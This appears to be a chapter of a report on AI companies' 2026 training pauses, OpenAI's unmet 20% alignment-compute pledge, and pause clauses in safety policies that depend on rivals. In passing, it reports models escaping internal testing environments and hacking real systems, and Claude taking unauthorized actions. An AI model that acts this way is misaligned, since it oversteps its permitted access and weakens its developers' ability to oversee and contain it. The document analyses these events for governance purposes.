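This was OpenAI's second training pause in about two months. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune on August 18, mentions a two-week pause after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, because it thought the model's hacking ability might reach the "critical" level in its risk framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected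 systems without step-by-step human guidance.

The September pause had no fixed length, and only OpenAI could judge whether it had met the condition for ending the pause. The reinforcement learning run that METR began examining in November was OpenAI's largest to date, so large-scale training had probably resumed by then.

### Anthropic's four delays

Amodei announced Anthropic's delays on November 30 in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The delays apply to different stages and have different reasons.

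| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | While it tested the model further | Its monitoring and controls needed strengthening |
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | The security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment needed work |
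| Use of each new model that "advances the frontier" in research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment | To take a small step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself |

Some news reports confused Anthropic's pause in releases, which has no end date, with its six-week delay to pretraining. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) opens by describing a paused release and then gives its length as six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, leads with the paused releases, while Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, leads with the training delay. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the first would have a quite different idea of what Anthropic had given up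 from someone who read only the second.

The pause in releases reverses Anthropic's choice in June, when it launched Fable 5 with broad classifiers instead of waiting for precise ones. Amodei wrote only that the classifiers fell short of the standard more capable models require. Anthropic had been willing to sell a model that blocked too much, so it is more likely worried that the classifiers let too much through.

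Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to guard against theft of a model's weights (its parameters), since a thief could run the model without any of Anthropic's classifiers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Amodei also said the delay could run past January if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress.

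An earlier Anthropic pause did follow incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), published on September 1, reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Anthropic also gave pretraining researchers security work and stopped developing new product features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work.

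The 14-day wait addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei fears future models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposed a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, so the experiment is about a sixth to a quarter as long. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

### Early delays and late delays

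A developer that delays a finished model loses sales almost immediately. It has already paid to train the model, rivals keep improving, and the model's successor may still arrive on schedule. If Anthropic had launched Fable 5 six weeks later without moving the date of Fable 5.1, the model would have lost nearly half its time as the company's newest public model. The formula for the cost of the Mythos hold describes this kind of loss.

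Postponing pretraining doesn't reduce sales for months, because the model wouldn't have been on sale yet. In the meantime, the developer can use the chips for experiments or to serve customers, and if customers are already waiting for capacity, the delay may raise revenue at first. The loss comes later, when the postponed model and perhaps its successors reach the market behind schedule.

How far a postponed training run sets a company back depends on what its researchers do while they wait. If they keep finding better training methods, a run that starts in January can use methods that weren't ready in November. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that in the group's model, a six-week pretraining delay with other research continuing pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median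 of only two to three days. Researchers therefore recover about 95% of the lost time in the model, though Lifland thought it slightly underestimated the delay.

Lifland's estimate of two or three days is for dangerous capabilities, though, and Anthropic's next product could still be weeks late. A delay can therefore substantially hurt a company's business while hardly slowing the technology. Anthropic said it aimed to use the six weeks to improve security and alignment, so the delay could be worthwhile even if Lifland's estimate is right.

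The 14-day wait seems much shorter, but it repeats with every new frontier model. As with late internal access to Mythos, the cost is slower research. If researchers work $s$ times as fast with the new model, a wait of $w$ days sets them back by

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days at the new pace. A model that makes them 25% faster gives $s = 1.25$ and a loss of 2.8 days, so five such models would cost two weeks. If each model doubled their speed, they would lose seven days each time. The wait costs more as AI becomes more useful for research, which is also when Amodei most wants to slow it down.

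Lifland used a far more elaborate model and called the wait "non-negligible". If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, the median delay would be about two weeks for full automation of AI research and about four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work. Waits of 60 to 90 days would lengthen these delays to about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The estimate for these longer waits generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

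Postponing a training run and cancelling a model also have different safety benefits. Postponement leaves time to prepare alignment methods that must be applied before or during pretraining, such as the synthetic documents that made a small model choose fewer misaligned actions. It also means there are no weights to steal yet. But a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained, and OpenAI discovered the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra only after it had paid for most of the work.

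### The distance between the leading companies

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The claim about US companies fits the available evidence. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was about four months ahead of OpenAI in hacking skill in the spring, with a wide margin of error. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 12 weeks after Fable 5, at the same price. Release dates are a rough guide, since the two models weren't equally good at everything, but they also suggest a gap of months.

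Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, would be a more direct comparison for a delay in pretraining. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's trend since GPT-3.5, and on December 4 Kaplan (2026) added Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan points out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two companies with the same loss could therefore still be months apart in what they can sell.

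Whether six weeks is "very substantial" depends on how much of the delay remains at launch. If all of it remains, it uses up almost half of a three-month lead, or between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers. If researchers make up most of the time, the effect is slight. Amodei also had an interest in making the sacrifice look large. Roger Dearnaley commented on StanislavKrym's post that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems in the fall. If so, Anthropic's position relative to its closest rival may have changed very little.

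### What rivals did

No competitor appears to have announced a matching postponement in the first days after Amodei's essay. OpenAI had already made its own pauses, and it mainly contributed a proposal. Pachocki suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and was eager to work on shared measures, but he described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The exchange is unusually open for companies that rarely share such data, but so far it has not led either one to accept further delay.

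Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic kept competing for customers. Two weeks before the essay, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had already cut its own price by 20%, so GPT-6.2 Astra cost the same as Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's latest public model.

OpenAI's sales pitch also mentioned its rival's safeguards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. OpenAI noted that Fable's score excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in. Since the two models cost the same per token, most of the cost difference must come from Fable using far more tokens. The caveat about the fallback is fair, but it also reminds buyers that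 their work on Fable sometimes goes to another model.

None of this was a response to the November delays, which Anthropic hadn't yet announced. But it does show that OpenAI, which had paused its most advanced training in September, was selling more aggressively than ever by November. It released Sol 6.1, Sol 6.2 and Astra 6.2 within eight weeks of the pause. No one appears to have published evidence that customers left either company because of a delay.

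### Pressure from outside the market

Both companies had reasons to slow down that were unrelated to customers. CyberScoop reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. A company whose agents have entered government websites has to consider how the government might respond.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public one day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House and signed the accord on AI safety. OpenAI may not have chosen the date, since The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Jain's explanation of the test results is enough to account for the decision. The timing looks good for OpenAI because its president, Greg Brockman, was due to attend the meeting, but it was also awkward because Altman was due to open the company's annual developer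 conference the same day as the meeting.

Employees also pushed for caution. According to Japan Today, OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the concerns about Astra. Fortune (2026) reported on September 2 that senior leaders and many employees at Anthropic had signed a letter calling for companies to coordinate on pacing.

By the time of Amodei's essay, voters' hostility to AI and data centers had shaped the November midterm elections, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, had said that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. Amodei wants Congress to let the government block dangerous training and releases. No government appears to have ordered either company's delay, though the June shutdown of Fable 5 was ordered by a government.

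The episode is a weak test of whether a company can slow down alone, because both companies were under these pressures at once and neither faced a rival free of them.

### The critics

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the late-summer pauses a good first step but told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". That objection applies equally to the later pauses. He also thought that the companies still lacked serious preventative controls. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

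A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pretraining delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the six weeks on their later training anyway. Another reply was that such a public announcement would be risky to fake, because someone inside would expose it. Evaluators with employee-like access might also notice. Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Still, outsiders can't see the schedule Anthropic would have followed without the delay, so they can't measure how much it gave up.

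Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the delays. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's safety practices attract talented recruits, which pushes rivals to adopt the same practices. He concedes that this works better when Anthropic is in the lead and that staying ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's practices are still woefully inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify the acceleration.

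Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The two men mainly disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects that reducing the risks that far will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China.

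They also disagree about method. Amodei is open to limiting companies' compute for AI research, but prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety, because a company could then earn permission to continue by making its models safer. Lifland favors compute limits because a threshold rule requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and he thinks the science of assessing risk is too weak to avoid disputes. A regulator could enforce a compute limit mostly by counting chips and hours.

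## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for alignment

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to set aside a fifth of its compute for alignment. This is the best-known promise a company has made about its compute. Ten months later, OpenAI dissolved the team that was supposed to lead the work. Promises like this are hard to check because counting a company's chips doesn't show what it uses them for. The same problem complicates any limit on compute for AI research.

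### The pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a research team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, a problem the company said it couldn't yet solve. OpenAI expected RLHF to fail on such systems. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead the team and try to solve the core technical problems in four years. OpenAI promised the project "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

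The plan needed a lot of compute because the team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align more capable systems. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to see whether its methods caught them. In Leike's terms, this compute is a development cost, but not one tied to any single product. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* treats the search for a solution that works at every scale as a one-time cost that shouldn't count toward the cost of aligning today's models.

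Leike wrote on Twitter at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Most of OpenAI's existing alignment team moved to the new team, but OpenAI described the project as an addition to its work on the safety of products like ChatGPT.

### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the alignment team's work, all of whom said the team never got anything close to 20%.

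OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the Superalignment team's was far below the promised level. Researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

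Five sources said the team's chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without the only member influential enough to win arguments about chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Both accounts could be true. If the shortage did come first, the boardroom fight can't fully explain it, and a likely cause is that other teams had uses for the same chips that would produce results sooner.

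Leike announced his resignation on May 17, 2024, days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by telling OpenAI's employees he was counting on them to change the culture. OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

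Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They favored rigorous testing of models in development over theoretical work on making much more powerful ones safe. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment on the 20%.

Before the end of May, the company announced a safety committee under Altman. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) described it as a new team with the same charge. A committee can review decisions but doesn't run experiments, so it couldn't replace a research group that needed chips. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

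### Twenty percent of what, and when

Most of the evidence on the team's compute comes from anonymous sources, who had reason not to give their names. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their equity if they criticized it, although Altman said the company had never taken any back. Leike did complain about the shortage under his own name. The team was almost certainly short of compute, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording could mean very different amounts of compute.

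One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. To compare these readings, let one unit be a full year's use of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, it would have used 1, 2, 4 and 8 units over the four years, or 15 altogether.

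| Reading of the pledge | Alignment compute in the first year | Over four years | Share of all 15 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the 2023 compute every year | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.3% |
| 5% every year | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.3% |
| 1% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.3% |

The highest first-year figure is twenty times the lowest. Even under the most generous reading, alignment would get only about a twentieth of the company's compute over the period, because the pledge covered only compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The doubling is an assumption, and faster growth would make the share smaller.

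Under the last reading, a team that got 1% in its first year was on schedule. That schedule is also the worst one for safety if *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) is right. Gan, an economist, models an AI lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers later danger, so early work helps for longer. When the lab takes the extra safety compute from customers and spends it early, the modeled probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts out smaller. The size of these reductions depends on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, but the advantage of starting early is plausible.

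The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it could cover chips that a company owns, rents, or has contracted to receive years later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers use and distinguishes this from what they own, since some mainly rent from cloud companies. If "secured" included contracts for future delivery, OpenAI's 20% was a share of more compute than it was running in July 2023.

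OpenAI also promised the compute to the alignment problem, not specifically to the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted alignment work elsewhere in the company. Kahn's sources knew about the Superalignment team's budget, which doesn't rule out that spending. But if OpenAI had been spending anything like 20% of its compute on alignment elsewhere, it could easily have answered a damaging story by saying so, and it didn't.

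Someone would then have to decide which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capabilities work so that a law or a voluntary commitment could limit the compute companies spend on it. They consider the boundary too fuzzy to measure perfectly. They propose counting doubtful work as capabilities, since companies would otherwise relabel it, and ignoring activities that use little compute. If a team trained a reward model that made a chatbot both more honest and more popular, the work would probably count as capabilities under their approach, whereas a company trying to reach 20% would want to call it alignment.

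OpenAI itself kept the record of how much compute it gave to alignment. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company isn't running other compute out of their sight. The second task is probably harder when a company rents from several suppliers.

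Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies behind the White House accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Those auditors could check a compute pledge only if the companies gave them the compute records.

### InstructGPT: under 2% of the compute, perhaps 5–20% of the cost

The 20% is far more than OpenAI had needed to align a product. Ouyang and colleagues measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second for a whole day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. For the largest InstructGPT, fine-tuning on sample answers took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60:

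$$\frac{4.9 + 60}{3640} \approx 1.8\%$$

Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. His figure is higher than the 1.8% because it covers all the development taxes on his list, including staff and paid feedback, not only compute. The 1.8% also leaves out the smaller reward models and any experiments before the final run. Even if pretraining compute had been GPT-3's only cost, the final runs would account for about a third of Leike's low estimate and less than a tenth of his high one. People therefore probably accounted for most of the cost of aligning InstructGPT.

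Leike thought that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken about the same effort. If a new model costs ten times as much to develop as GPT-3 and alignment costs the same as before, his estimate of 5–20% of development cost falls to 0.5–2%. In practice, he said, developers put larger teams on larger models because there is more at stake. But the percentage can still fall even if a company increases its safety spending every year.

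Superalignment's plan to run an automated researcher at vast scale required chips more than people to rank answers, so a 20% share of compute made sense for it in a way that it wouldn't have for InstructGPT. A shortage of chips therefore hurt this team more than it would have hurt one that spent mostly on salaries.

### Anthropic's 6% and the other developers

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

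One week is a short sample, and a large training run that started that week would have lowered the share even if no one did less safety research. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the total effort (IT之家, a Chinese technology site, relays this in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)). The InstructGPT figures support that caution. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such numbers, which would make them more credible than OpenAI's pledge was.

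The 6% also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, because the base is different. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a compute report that makes the difference clear. The numbers are invented. Capability research gets 64% of the company's compute, customers 19%, classifiers and similar safeguards 4%, and other research, including safety, 4%. If all of that other research is safety work, the same company can truthfully report several figures:

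| What counts as safety | Base | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | Research compute only | 5.9% |
| Safety research and safeguards | All compute | 8% |

Anthropic's 6% figure uses the second base. The company expected to spend 56 cents on compute for each dollar of second-quarter revenue, or about $6.5 billion in total. If half of that, $3.25 billion, went to research, 6% of the research half would be a little under $0.2 billion for the quarter. This estimate leaves out salaries, which were probably the largest part of the tax for InstructGPT. Epoch AI breaks down spending at three AI companies but can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

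Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) cover total compute. To estimate safety spending, outsiders would also need the share that goes to safety, like Anthropic's 6%, and they can't work out that share from the totals. They would also need to know how many people work on safety at each company, which again depends on how safety work is defined. The roughly 25 people left on the Superalignment team in May 2024 are easy to classify, but it is unclear whether to count the 150 or so product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026.

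The sums involved have grown greatly since 2023. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so one percent of that compute is worth about $8 billion over the life of the contracts. He also thinks the S-1 plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may have more to do with the document's audience than with the company's plans, since a company about to sell shares has good reason to sound like an ordinary business.

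*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, calls for companies to commit a larger share, a quarter of their compute, to safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The post compares this with nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. The comparison leaves out that nuclear operators pay for safety because they and their competitors all need a license. An AI company that gave up a quarter of its compute would do so alone.

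### Research that also improves the product

Some of this spending has commercial benefits. OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, so at least part of what OpenAI spent on alignment was product development. In a profile of Amodei, Fortune similarly argues that Anthropic's research on making models follow instructions, and on why they produce the answers they do, also matters to businesses. If a project costs $10 million and brings in $7 million of extra profit, the tax is $3 million. Counted this way, Anthropic's 6% overstates what safety costs the company.

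The problem with this argument is that research that pays for itself doesn't need a pledge to protect it. A company under pressure will keep a project that returns $12 million on $10 million and look for savings among those that return nothing. Superalignment was especially exposed to cuts because it concerned systems that didn't exist yet. OpenAI also meant to share the results widely and help make other companies' models safe, so competitors would have received much of the benefit free. After Leike left, Altman and Brockman described an approach that emphasized testing models in development, which is much closer to what a company selling those models needs anyway.

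The total can therefore stay the same while its division changes a lot. Suppose a company gives 20 units of compute to safety, 12 for work that also improves its products and 8 for work that doesn't. If it later gives 17 to the first kind and 3 to the second, it will still report 20. To tell whether competition is eroding safety work, one has to track the compute for work that doesn't improve products.

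Superalignment is only one case, and Sutskever's quarrel with Altman complicates it. Anthropic has since moved researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a counterexample, though it did so after its models had misbehaved in public and politicians were paying attention. Its ownership may also help. According to its S-1, a class of stock held by its founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors can't easily force the company to drop unprofitable research. The founders can still drop it themselves, and at OpenAI managers rather than shareholders turned down the requests for chips.

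Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company helps explain why managers might refuse to give safety research 20% of all compute. Raising its share from 4% would take 16 percentage points from other uses. Serving customers uses only 19%, so taking all 16 points from there would nearly end the business. Taking them from capability research would cut that research's compute by a quarter, in an industry where the leaders are months apart.

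Gan's model gives a reason to be wary of overlap between safety and capability work, even when it makes safety cheaper for the company. In the model, committing a fixed share of compute before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside unless that research also advances capability. In that case, some of the compute meant to reduce the danger presumably brings it closer. RLHF is the obvious candidate, since it made models more useful as well as better behaved.

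## Promises to pause that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written rules for stopping work on a dangerous model, and those rules depend partly on how careful their rivals are. Such promises are easier to examine than OpenAI's promise of compute for alignment, which was a single phrase whose exact meaning nobody could establish. Companies set out their promises to stop in long policy documents, and Anthropic keeps every old version of its policy online.

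### Anthropic's promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Models with more dangerous abilities needed stricter safeguards. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its weights hard for criminals to steal. Before releasing it, experts had to try and fail to extract dangerous information from it.

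Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it could build stronger models before it could meet the safety requirements for them. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as extra computing, grew fourfold. If a test showed warning signs and the safeguards for the next safety level weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training while it analyzed the danger. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

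A footnote explained that Anthropic measured danger against what people could already do without advanced AI, so a model's level could fall if, say, defenses against biological attack improved. But Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It would make an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the policy as a set of protocols the company was "unilaterally adopting".

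Anthropic's board could change the policy containing this promise after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, as long as the company published the change before acting on it.

### A footnote in 2024 and a rewrite in 2026

Anthropic first made its safeguards depend on rivals in October 2024, 16 months before the change that made headlines. A footnote in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers the case where a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. If that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and work to persuade the US government to regulate. A footnote in the 2023 version had ruled out this reasoning.

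The main text of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required a pause. If the company lacked level 3 safeguards, it could first use quicker substitutes, such as switching users to a weaker model on dangerous subjects. If those weren't enough, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

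Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, has no general rule to pause when safeguards lag. Anthropic also removed the line about finances and the steps for withdrawing a model or deleting its weights.

| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | Effect of rivals' conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | None, except in an extreme emergency |
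| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Use substitutes, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models | Anthropic may lower its requirements if a rival is careless |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay in two situations only | Both situations depend on rivals |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, and "strongly consider" pausing in others | The same |

The rewritten policy, version 3.0, separates what Anthropic will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, version 2.2 required protection against theft by governments for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 recommends that the whole industry adopt comparable security, but Anthropic's own plan for such models consists of ambitious security research and close monitoring of its internal development work.

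Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Its new duties include a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it described as "not hard commitments".

### When Anthropic must still delay

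An appendix to version 3.0 lists the two situations in which Anthropic must delay. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this duty ends if it stops believing its lead is significant.

In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own safety matches or exceeds theirs.

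The appendix doesn't require a delay when a careless rival is close behind. If a competitor adopts a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but doesn't have to delay.

Version 3.0 also defines "highly capable" narrowly, as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. A model that helped terrorists design a new pathogen but did little to speed up AI research would trigger neither duty to delay.

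The first situation is unlikely if, as Amodei says, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, because a lead that short does not clearly show that nobody else will soon have a comparable model.

The second situation requires good news about every relevant competitor at once. Suppose there are four, each has an 80% chance of being careful, and Anthropic has a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about a careful one. If these chances are independent, the probability that Anthropic has strong evidence about all four is

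$$(0.8 \times 0.7)^4 \approx 0.10$$

Perfect evidence would raise this only to $0.8^4$, or 41%. The real figure may be higher because companies' safety practices probably improve or worsen together, but a single secretive company would still remove the duty to pause.

Until 2026, Anthropic had to pause unless it could point to an emergency or a careless rival, but now it has to pause only if it has strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and in those cases it is free to go ahead.

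If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high but justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

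In April, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and described this as a clarification. By July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company stated that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This wording indicates its intentions but adds no obligation.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High threshold in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what the Critical safeguards should be. Until it had, its rule was to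 "halt further development".

The same version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI attached four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
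4. It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote in that it applies only after a rival has released a system, while Anthropic could act when a rival was on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI also has to make any adjustment public. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met each condition, and its leadership can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework, subject to oversight by a board committee.

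The third condition is weaker than it seems. Suppose the first unguarded model creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe and each additional one adds a percentage point. Four more developers could each say they added little risk, but together they would raise the chance to 14%. The argument is strongest when attackers can already get everything they need from the first model, and weaker when a second model is better at some part of the attack or easier to jailbreak.

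Google DeepMind and Meta have also made their safeguards depend on what other developers do. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some measures for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether similar organizations did. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, reserved its highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, so a model may no longer count if a rival's model already enables the same outcome. OpenAI's thresholds avoided this problem by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

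### The companies' reasons and the critics' case

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the 2026 rewrite in a Time interview quoted by Futurism. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar concerns and suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

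Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

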